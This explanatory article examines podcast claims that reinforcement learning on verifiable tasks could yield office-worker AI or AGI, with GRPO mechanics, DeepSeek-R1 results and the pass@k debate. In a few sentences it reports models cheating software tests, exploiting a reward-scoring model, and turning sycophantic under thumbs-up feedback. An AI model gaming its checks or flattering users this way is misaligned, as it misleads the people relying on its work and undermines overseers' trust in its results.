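# The podcast case that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is enough for near-term AGI

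## What did the researchers claim, and when?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks trains AI systems by trial and error on work that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that must pass a set of tests. In podcast interviews in 2024 and 2025, researchers at three leading AI companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, discussed where such training might lead. The most confident of them, Sholto Douglas, believed by May 2025 that an AI system able to take over an ordinary office job was very likely within two years and close to inevitable within five. By one account, he also believed that the same method was enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Evidence for the first claim does not always support the second.

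A language model is a program that reads and writes text. Developers first pre-train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things, receives a score, and the training software changes it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Originally, the scores came mostly from people, who said which of two answers they preferred. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the result, such as whether a chess player won the game. RL with verifiable rewards is abbreviated as RLVR.

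An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps to finish a task. For example, an agent could claim a travel expense by opening the inbox, finding the receipts and filling in the form, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, although speakers use different thresholds. A drop-in white-collar worker, which is a more modest target, is an AI system that an employer can put in an office job much as it would a new remote employee.

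### The interviews of 2024

Douglas and his friend Trenton Bricken first discussed these matters publicly in March 2024, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them for his podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Douglas then worked at Google, mainly on making its language model, Gemini, run efficiently. Bricken worked at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a trained model. Neither man worked mainly on reinforcement learning, and it was not central to their predictions.

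They discussed why agents had so far disappointed. Patel suggested that models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks. Douglas attributed the problem to too few "nines of reliability", where a 90 percent success rate is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish ten steps in a row only about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish ten steps about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time. Douglas expected the missing nine to come from the next increase in model size, which meant more pre-training.

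Douglas did see the appeal of learning from results. He cited Google DeepMind's work on geometry, where a program can check proofs, so developers can generate them in bulk and train on the ones that hold. But when Patel described a whole firm of AI agents that learned only from whether the firm made a profit, Douglas called this "the dream of reinforcement learning" and said he did not expect it to be the first approach to work. He thought people would have to take great care and supply many finer signals along the way. Bricken added that a model cannot learn from a reward it never earns. Douglas made a more limited forecast for the next couple of years, that AI systems would do many of his daily software tasks and speed up his research.

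Two months later, in May 2024, a more senior figure, John Schulman, took up the idea of training directly on long tasks. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT, and he ran the company's post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training. In an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he said that within one or two years models would be able to carry out a whole coding project, writing the files, testing them and revising the result, whereas models at the time could suggest a single function. He expected easy gains because most training data still covered single steps, and developers had barely begun to train models on longer projects, by RL or any other means.

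Patel then asked, if models are already clever from moment to moment and training on long tasks teaches them to stay coherent, what would separate them from a human colleague. Schulman admitted that he could not say exactly, but he doubted that better coherence would be "all it takes to get to AGI". He said models also had trouble thinking hard and attending to what people asked of them, and human experts might bring taste or an ability to deal with ambiguity that longer training would not supply. He also foresaw mundane obstacles, such as difficulty operating ordinary software, but did not expect them to last.

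When Patel asked him to suppose that AGI arrived the following year, Schulman replied that he did not think it would, and added, "It could be two or three years instead." He was allowing for a possibility within a hypothetical about safety planning, which is weaker than the "plan for 2027 AGI" in the title of the published interview. He did agree that a company in OpenAI's position should reasonably plan for AGI arriving very soon. Asked at the end for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his job, he said "Maybe five years", or around 2029. His job was leading research, so this is arguably a bolder forecast than his remark about AGI, although he gave it in a single line and without argument.

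### The claim of May 2025

Douglas and Bricken made the full case fourteen months after their first visit, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), released on 22 May. (LLM stands for large language model.) Douglas had by then moved to Anthropic, where he worked on scaling up RL, while Bricken still worked on interpretability. Douglas told Patel that, since their first visit, "RL in language models has finally worked". He said the field now had an algorithm that could match a human expert's reliability and performance, given the right feedback.

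Douglas immediately qualified this claim, saying that the conclusive demonstrations were in competitive programming and mathematics. He asked listeners to picture two axes, one for how intellectually difficult a task is and the other for how long it takes. There was evidence that models could do very difficult tasks, but not yet that they could do very long ones, and he described the agents of the day as taking their first stumbling steps.

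He also withdrew his diagnosis of the year before, and now thought that a lack of reliability was probably not what had been holding agents back. In his view, they did well on hard but clearly defined problems and badly on vague ones that called for exploration, and the best predictor of success was whether someone could give them a good feedback loop. Bricken disagreed and still thought that reliability was the obstacle. The disagreement matters because a lack of reliability suggests improving the existing training, whereas a lack of feedback suggests that progress will depend on which kinds of work people can find a way to score.

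Douglas made the main forecast late in the conversation, when Patel was asking about the more extreme futures that AI might bring. He said people were "almost guaranteed to get", at the very least, "a drop-in white collar worker at some point in the next five years", and called this a strong statement. He added, "I think it's very likely in two, but it seems almost overdetermined in five." Counted from the date of the interview, those periods end in May 2027 and May 2030. He gave no percentages for either forecast. "Overdetermined" is the stronger word because it implies that several independent routes lead to the same outcome, so blocking one would not prevent it.

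Bricken was the main advocate of one of those routes. He argued that companies would automate office tasks within five years even if AI progress stopped and models turned out to lack general intelligence, because the tasks were so valuable and data on them was so easy to collect. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient for this if developers had enough of the right data.

The most widely reported remark was Douglas's warning of a "pretty terrible decade", which Fortune (2025) covered in June. In the interview, he was describing a period in which AI has taken over office work, but robots still cannot build things and automated laboratories have not yet produced new medicines, so people lose their jobs and gain little in return. Patel was not convinced, since people able to do physical work alongside cheap AI labour might see their wages rise. Douglas's scenario includes automated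 offices but lacks most of what people expect AGI to bring.

The record on AGI itself is thinner. The question in the interview's title is the host's, and neither guest answered it with a date. Douglas came closest when he invited listeners to assume human-level intelligence "in a few years", in a discussion of what values such a system should have. The explicit claim comes from another conversation that spring, on the investment firm Redpoint's podcast, around the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. According to TubeGraph, a site of machine-written video summaries, Douglas said that pre-training plus RL was believed to be sufficient for AGI, that the trend lines showed no sign of bending, and that the limits would be energy and computing power. According to the same summary, he expected drop-in AI remote workers by 2027 and models capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or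 2028, or at least by the end of the decade.

A machine summary can leave out hedges or conditions, so its wording is not good evidence of how sure Douglas was. This hardly matters for his views on office work, because he told Patel much the same in his own words, but it matters a good deal for his views on whether the method is enough for AGI. The summary does show how far his thinking had moved since March 2024, when he looked to larger models for the next step. According to TubeGraph, his answer to whether many more orders of magnitude of pre-training computation were still necessary was a conclusive no.

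### The argument in five premises

The argument below is pieced together from answers to different questions, most of which Douglas and Bricken gave to Patel in May 2025, because no speaker set it out in order.

1. RL produces expert performance wherever the feedback is good. This is the lesson Douglas drew from competitive programming and mathematics.

2. RL adds new abilities to a model. Patel raised the suspicion that it merely brings out abilities that pre-training has already put there. Douglas answered that RL had taught DeepMind's programs to play chess and go beyond the human level, and that nothing in the algorithm prevents the same in language models if developers spend enough computation on it.

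3. RL extends from short tasks to long ones. Douglas argued that a long task can even be easier to judge, because it ends in something plain, such as a website that works or a business that earns money. The model must first be good enough to succeed some of the time.

4. RL extends beyond mathematics and code. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between software engineering and computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as an office worker does. He also expected training on a wide enough range of tasks to produce general skill, much as he thought broader pre-training had done between OpenAI's early GPT-2 and its later GPT-4.

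5. Whatever does not carry over, developers can train task by task. Set against the total of office salaries, the two men thought, the cost would be trivial.

The premises were not equally well supported when the two men put them forward. By Douglas's own account, only the first had conclusive support, and only in two fields. On the fourth, Bricken conceded that one habit models had learned from RL, abandoning a failed line of reasoning to try another, was not yet "generalizing incredibly well". The fifth concerns economics as much as machine learning, and nobody had tested it at anything like the necessary scale.

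### What each conclusion needs

The case for automating office work requires premises 1 and 3, because most office jobs consist of tasks that take hours or days. It also requires at least one of premises 4 and 5. For example, if skill at programming carries over to ledgers and spreadsheets, a model may be able to close a company's books each month with little special preparation. If it does not, a developer can collect examples of month-end accounts, write a program to score them, and train the model on those. The employer gets the same service either way, which is presumably why Douglas could call the outcome overdetermined.

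Premise 2 matters less for office work than one might expect. Suppose a pre-trained model already closes the books correctly once in a hundred attempts. Training it to succeed most of the time would add no new ability in the strict sense, but would still be worth a great deal to the employer. Bricken similarly told Patel that any real task allows so many possible actions that getting a model to concentrate on the sensible ones is most of what people want from it.

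The argument's conclusion is harder to support for AGI because premise 5 can no longer replace premise 4. Training task by task covers only the tasks that somebody has thought of, found a way to score and judged worth the expense. Human intellectual work also includes jobs that did not exist last year and problems whose solution nobody would recognise in advance. A system that met the usual definition of AGI would have to handle these too, so its skill must carry over to tasks it was not trained on. Premise 2 must also hold in its strong form, because the pre-trained model will never solve some problems, however many times it tries.

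An exchange about income tax shows how the two standards differ. Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes reliably by the end of 2026, and Douglas repeatedly said it would if someone at one of the laboratories cared enough to train for it. Patel, somewhat surprised, asked whether models would still be unable to do things that nobody had explicitly trained them to do. Douglas's answer supports the office-work forecast, since somebody will care about any task that employers pay enough people to do. It fits much less well with the idea that such a system is close to general intelligence. For the same reason, offices full of AI workers would not show that AGI was near if their makers had trained them one job at a time.

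The five premises leave out continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended, which bears on both conclusions. All five describe how a model acquires skill before anyone puts it to work, whereas new employees are often of little use in their first weeks and become valuable because they learn the job. Patel objected that the models he used could develop a good understanding of his work during a session but lost all of it when the session closed. Schulman had conceded to Patel a year earlier that current systems lacked something like this ability. Douglas expected learning on the job to begin appearing within a year or two and thought the obstacles were more social than technical, which his host disputed. Douglas left open whether written notes that a model consults would be enough, or whether the model itself would have to change with each user's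 feedback. If notes are not enough, a system could satisfy all five premises and still fall short of what an employer expects of a new colleague.

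## How does the training work, and why did maths and code come first?

All five premises concern one training procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained a family of open language models. The institute's researchers took the existing method for training on human preferences and replaced the part that predicted what people would like with a function that checks whether the answer is correct.

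### One round of training

The most common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes as a default for training language models to reason. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and scores it, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
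3. The training software compares each score with the group's average.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse-than-average attempts less likely.

Researchers call the result of the comparison the advantage. For attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, the formula is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

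Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. A correct attempt's advantage is larger when successes are rarer. It would be about +2.65 if only one of the eight attempts were correct, and about +0.38 if seven were.

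The software applies an attempt's advantage equally to every token in it. A correct solution may contain a pointless detour, and training will make the detour more likely along with the rest of the solution. This should even out over many attempts, since detours turn up in failures too. To limit how far the model moves, the full method also stops rewarding changes beyond a set size in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

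John Schulman and colleagues introduced an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. It compares each attempt's score with a forecast from a second model, usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also favours GRPO because a forecast from a half-finished answer is unreliable when the model may later revise what it has written.

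### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the attempts provide no training signal. The same happens when all eight are correct, but then the model has less to learn. In both cases the standard deviation is also 0, so the version of the formula in *F-GRPO* (2026) adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. With 16 attempts and a 10 percent chance of success on each, all 16 fail about 19 percent of the time. At a 1 percent chance, they all fail about 85 percent of the time, and at 0.1 percent, about 98 percent. *Don't Waste Mistakes* documents a training run with 16 attempts per question in which nearly 45 percent of groups failed completely early on and about 35 percent still did at the end. DAPO, a variant of the method, discards groups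 whose scores are all the same (*NGRPO*, 2025), but by then the developer has already paid for the compute to generate them.

Patel thought this was quite unlike human learning, because mathematicians who get stuck ask themselves why, and sometimes learn more from that than from an easy success. Bricken replied that failure is instructive only when it comes with feedback, and recalled being lost on undergraduate proofs until a teaching assistant showed him where he had gone wrong. Both have a point. When a group contains at least one success, the model does learn from the failed attempts, because the software makes them less likely. But a score of 0 doesn't show which step was wrong, and a person can often work that out alone.

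### Pre-training and human preferences

Pre-training doesn't have this problem. Bricken described it as a very dense form of reward. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, even if it was 1 percent or less. A page of text therefore yields hundreds of corrections. In RLVR, an attempt many pages long yields a single reward, so each reward takes more computation as tasks get longer.

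Developers could give a model more feedback by scoring each step of its solution. Guo and colleagues tried this, using a second model to do the scoring, but abandoned it. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model they were training learned to exploit the scoring model. They say others may still succeed with this approach.

Training on human preferences, the method that made chatbots pleasant to use, also gives one score per answer, but the score measures what people like. Douglas told Patel that this does not necessarily make a model better at difficult problems, because people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend, for example, to favour longer ones. He also called the thumbs-up button a potentially terrible source of reward, and cited a recent episode in which OpenAI's model had become sycophantic. When Claude writes code that is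 90 percent right, Douglas himself often closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants, which a training system could mistake for a rejection.

Guo and colleagues saw the effect in their own training. They built a model to score answers for helpfulness, using another model's judgments instead of human ones, and matched the lengths of good and bad examples so that it wouldn't favour long answers. As they trained against this scorer, the scores rose while performance on programming problems fell. They ended up using preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

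Checking programs make mistakes too, rejecting some correct answers and accepting some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Douglas acknowledged that models find ways to cheat software tests. He claimed only that rewards from such checks were much closer to the truth than people's preferences.

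### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Tulu 3* had described the method two months earlier, but as a last stage, after training on preferences. DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of what the method alone could do for a very large model that had only been pre-trained. The company called the resulting model R1-Zero, and then built R1, a more polished model.

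Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave it no examples of how to reason. They rewarded it for getting the answer right and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or more than five million attempts in total. The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors. They estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding pre-training, which costs far more.

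On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had shown the model how to go back over its work, and the team described one passage where it did so as an "aha moment". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its human-like descriptions after comments from reviewers at the journal *Nature*. One of those reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

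R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was poor at ordinary writing. For R1, the team first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then combined RL on checkable problems with about 800,000 worked examples and some preference training. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which the company had trained conventionally from the same base model.

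| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (% correct) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (% of human entrants beaten) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (% resolved) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests (score from an AI judge) | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero improved on V3 in the kinds of task that its training rewarded. It did far better in maths and coding competitions, about the same at repairing software, and much worse on open-ended requests. Tests can also score software repair, but Guo and colleagues explain that they had not applied RL to such work on a large scale because the tests took so long to run.

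R1 could have memorised some of the answers, because its pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and might have contained paraphrases of the test questions. The team therefore tested it on the 2025 examination, which came out after its training, and it solved 75 percent of the problems. Memorisation is thus unlikely to explain most of the gain, but the result does not show whether the training created new abilities or brought out existing ones.

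These scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. DeepSeek had used a modest amount of computation for RL, and other companies were already using more. Douglas noted in May 2025 that OpenAI had reported using ten times as much computation for o3 as for its predecessor o1, the company's first reasoning model.

### Why maths and code came first

Douglas and Bricken said maths and code came first mainly because the work is easy to check. Code can be run and tested, but there is no equivalent test for a great essay. Douglas thought AI was more likely to help win a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more stages at which somebody can check a result.

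A check that is easy to run can still take a lot of work to build. Guo and colleagues collected more than 7,600 programming problems from two competition websites that keep their tests private, so they had to make their own. They had a language model write programs that generated test cases, threw out the cases that correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught faulty solutions. This was possible because thousands of people had already submitted right and wrong answers to the same problems, and few office tasks have a similar record.

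Mathematics also offers problems at every level of difficulty. Douglas mentioned MATH, a widely used collection with five levels, so that a weak model can solve some problems and a better one still has room to improve. He thought a much harder set, FrontierMath, was useful only once models had mastered the easier one. When problems are far too hard, every attempt in a group scores zero, so the advantage formula gives the model nothing to learn from. R1-Zero's progress on MATH fits this pattern. It soon reached 90 to 95 percent on the three easiest levels, while its success at the hardest level climbed from about 55 percent to 90 percent over the whole run.

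The other two reasons concern the companies. Douglas said that coding was immensely valuable and somewhat more tractable than other work, so it made sense to put the next available researcher on it. He added that researchers like to work on the skills by which they judge their own intelligence. They respect a model that beats them at AIME but do not much care whether it is better than them at Excel.

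The forecast for office work depends on which reason mattered most. If models are bad at spreadsheets mainly because nobody has tried to improve them, a few months of attention should fix this. If the obstacle is checking, somebody must first find a way to score the work. DeepSeek's choices give some evidence that ease of checking mattered more than prestige or commercial value. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct, even though proofs have at least as much prestige as competition problems. Software repair, which is at least as valuable as competitive programming, got little training because the tests were slow. This is one company's experience, and a richer laboratory might have paid for the slower tests.

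Guo and colleagues suggest another cause: the base model had read a large amount of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones. By the same reasoning, a model would have less of a head start on work that people seldom write down, such as deciding which of three angry clients to call first.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

Near the end of the interview, Patel questioned the whole approach by comparing language models with AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. It could explore, it reached a very high intellectual level, and its method worked for more than one game, but it was not an early AGI that needed only a few additions. Patel asked why language models should be any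 different, and credited the argument to two earlier guests on his podcast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

Douglas answered that games of this kind are unusually well suited to RL. Both players have complete information about the board, and unless they draw, one wins. Even if both play badly, there is a better and a worse performance to learn from. Under the GRPO formula (which AlphaZero did not use), a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are always +1 and −1. The scores in a group can never all be zero. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, since the opponent improves at the same rate.

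Real tasks offer no such guarantee, because every attempt at an expense claim can fail. A program choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would have about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so in practice it would never earn a reward. After pre-training, a model has read enough about expense claims to get one right sometimes, and RL can start from there. AlphaZero never had this starting point, which Douglas called "the first rung". He also pointed out that in older RL research the learning curve stayed flat for a long time while the program learned the basic mechanics of its world, whereas language models start to improve almost at once.

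DeepSeek's failures support this account. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves. Larger models improved substantially, but size was not the whole explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version. RL seems to depend on the model already being able to solve some of the problems.

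The team also tried the search method behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, but could not get it to improve the model through repeated training. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than the moves in a chess game, and the team struggled to train a second model to judge which were promising. This fits Douglas's view that games are a special case, but it also weakens his case for premise 2, which rested partly on DeepMind's game-playing programs. If games suit RL unusually well, success in them is weaker evidence about what RL will do for language models.

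Douglas's reply explains why AlphaZero never developed into a general system, and why RL began to work on language models when it did. It does not show that RL can turn language models into general systems. A model that sometimes succeeds at filling in a form may never succeed at running a department, and it would then get no reward to learn from on the larger task. Even in mathematics, which features heavily in models' training data, *Don't Waste Mistakes* found large numbers of questions on which 16 attempts produced no correct answer. Guo and colleagues were optimistic about any task that a program can check, but regarded other tasks as an open problem.

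Douglas also had the benefit of hindsight when he identified what AlphaZero was missing. In 2017 an admirer might have said, correctly, that it lacked only some knowledge of the world, but supplying that knowledge took several years and an entirely different kind of training, on a large share of the text that people have written. Patel wanted to know whether language models are missing something equally large, and the only evidence on that is how they perform on work outside mathematics and code.

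## Does the training add new abilities or sharpen old ones?

Premise 2 depends on whether RL teaches a model something new or makes it more likely to succeed in a single attempt using what it already knows. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics might mean either. Patel raised the second possibility with his guests in May 2025, citing a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing in which a model without RL did as well as its RL-trained version if it had enough tries. He asked whether RL was creating new capabilities or "just putting the blinders on them".

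### How to measure what a model can do at all

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

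pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The score for a set of problems is the average of the scores on the individual problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before RL) has a 2 percent chance of solving each one per attempt. After RL, the model has a 90 percent chance of solving one problem per attempt and no chance of solving the other.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After RL |
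|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when only one answer is needed. But it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both and scores higher with 35 or more attempts.

### The Tsinghua results

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared base and RL-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, with *k* up to 128 on some and 1,024 on others. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with pictures. The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models usually overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter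 base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

The base models could solve most of the problems that the trained models could. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

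The team also ran its own training on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about 5 percentage points. On MATH500, an easier set, the model did very slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts after training with any of six RL algorithms (96.4 to 97.4 percent, against 96.2). These results are stronger evidence that RL added little than that it always takes something away.

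Guessing probably inflates the AIME scores somewhat, but it cannot fully explain why the base models catch up when given many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right answer to about 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school arithmetic set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The team also removed 12 AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and the curves looked much the same. The base models caught up on programming too, where lucky guesses are even less likely because a program must pass every test.

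The paper attributes this limit to pre-training, which guides what the model tries. An attempt very unlike anything the base model would write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL strengthens attempts that were already fairly likely. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, does not have this limit. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every value of *k*.

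### The replies on compute and on narrowing

Douglas replied that the study had used Llama and Qwen models, and he suspected that it had used far less computation for RL than had gone into pre-training. He considered the amount of computation a decent proxy for how much new knowledge training adds. He also cited DeepMind's game-playing programs as a precedent.

He was right about the scale. In the longest run that Yue and colleagues did themselves, the model made 8 attempts at each of 128 questions in each of 450 steps, or about 460,000 attempts. R1-Zero made more than five million and had nearly a hundred times as many parameters. The study may have been too small to find new abilities, but that is not evidence that more computation produces them. The comparison with games is also weak, for the reasons given earlier.

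Patel asked why, in that case, the companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on pre-training and only about a million on RL. Douglas compared the low RL spending to delaying a space mission until faster ships are available. He said developers wanted to be sure of the algorithm before paying for a large run, and he expected RL spending to rise quickly.

Bricken agreed that scale was the most important objection. He added that RL must be able to teach new things, because developers could in principle replace all of pre-training with some form of RL. He also argued, without disputing the finding, that real tasks mostly require narrowing a model's choices to sensible actions.

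Douglas also accepted part of the sceptics' case. Other researchers had reported that a model could improve after RL on a single example. He thought the model was only learning to use habits it already had, such as backtracking and formatting its answer properly, so that it started to earn rewards. Real learning, he thought, probably came later. Near the end of the episode, Patel asked for an open problem that would establish an aspiring researcher's reputation. Douglas suggested a question he had answered with some confidence two hours earlier: whether a model learns to do more than its "previous pass at K".

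### Larger models and longer training

Yue and colleagues addressed the point about scale themselves. On their website, they did not rule out that larger models and more data would change the result, and said they were comparing R1-Zero with its base model. In a later talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they presented a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that they described as trained purely by RLVR and close to the frontier in reasoning. They said their conclusion still held. This weakens the objection that the effect is limited to small models, but this test covered only one model, and frontier models have advanced considerably since mid-2025.

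The success of commercial reasoning models does not answer the question either. In the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, one participant found the paper's result hard to reconcile with what such models could do. A commenter pointed out that many of them were not trained with RL alone. DeepSeek's R1, for example, also learned from hundreds of thousands of worked examples, so the fair comparison is between R1-Zero, which was trained with RL alone, and its base model.

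The best-known evidence for Douglas's view comes from NVIDIA, whose researchers ran RL for many more steps, a method they call ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). NVIDIA says this expanded what its models could solve, which contradicts the downward trend in the Tsinghua run. It also says that progress levelled off, and it has since developed a successor, BroRL. NVIDIA reports that BroRL gives shorter answers and higher accuracy in mathematics and code, but a model can improve in both ways without solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

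A similar dispute arose over AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They concluded that the starting model already had the ability. In a sense it did, but hardly anyone would say that a person can solve a problem if they get it right once in five thousand tries.

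Work from 2026 mostly agrees with the Tsinghua team about ordinary RLVR:

- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement in single-attempt scores into parts and concludes that RL mainly helps models finish their answers and get them right more reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems. It also cites earlier research in which problems that only the RL-trained model could solve made up 0 to 1 percent of AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 attempts. Other researchers it cites got much of the benefit of RL with rewards unrelated to correctness, which would be strange if the rewards were teaching mathematics.

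- *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes RL on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. The single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points, while the score for 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The guide concludes flatly that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. This is too strong for the evidence, since the fall is what one would see if the model had solved 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20.

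- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of AIME and on MATH500. Ordinary RLVR changed the average score for 256 attempts by −0.5 points.

Cai and colleagues then picked 10 problems that a model could solve only after dozens of attempts and 10 that it could not solve in 256, and had a teacher model write out solutions. They trained the model briefly on these solutions before applying RL, and ran the whole procedure three times. The average score for 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models. The result is encouraging for a company that wants a more capable model, whichever part of the training produces the gain. It is weaker support for Douglas's claim about learning from reward alone, because the method needs a teacher that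 can already produce useful solutions.

None of these three experiments matches the scale of training Douglas had in mind. They show what RLVR usually does with modest resources, but not what it does when a company spends as much on it as on pre-training.

### New combinations of old skills

RL may also add new abilities by sharpening old ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL on shorter tasks raises its success to 95 percent per step, it will complete the whole task about 36 percent of the time. A pass@k test would count this as a new ability, although the base model could already do every step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new chains of reasoning in this way, by improving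 the steps a model can already sometimes do.

The cleanest test uses invented functions. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as *f* and *g* but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)), in which the output of *g* becomes the input of *f*. RL then helped the models learn to combine functions, a skill they could apply in new settings. Because the researchers controlled what the models had seen, they could be more confident that the models had not already learned the combination in pre-training.

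*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that simulate moving objects. A model that had practised individual features, such as a rotating box or a moving one, had to write programs that combined them in ways it had not trained on. Before RL it almost never produced a fully correct program, but afterwards it did so 60 to 70 percent of the time on several such combinations. When a problem required a qualitatively different idea, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly, its success rate stayed near zero. The paper's explanation is that the model can simply merge code modules, whereas a new kind of problem may require a new step of reasoning.

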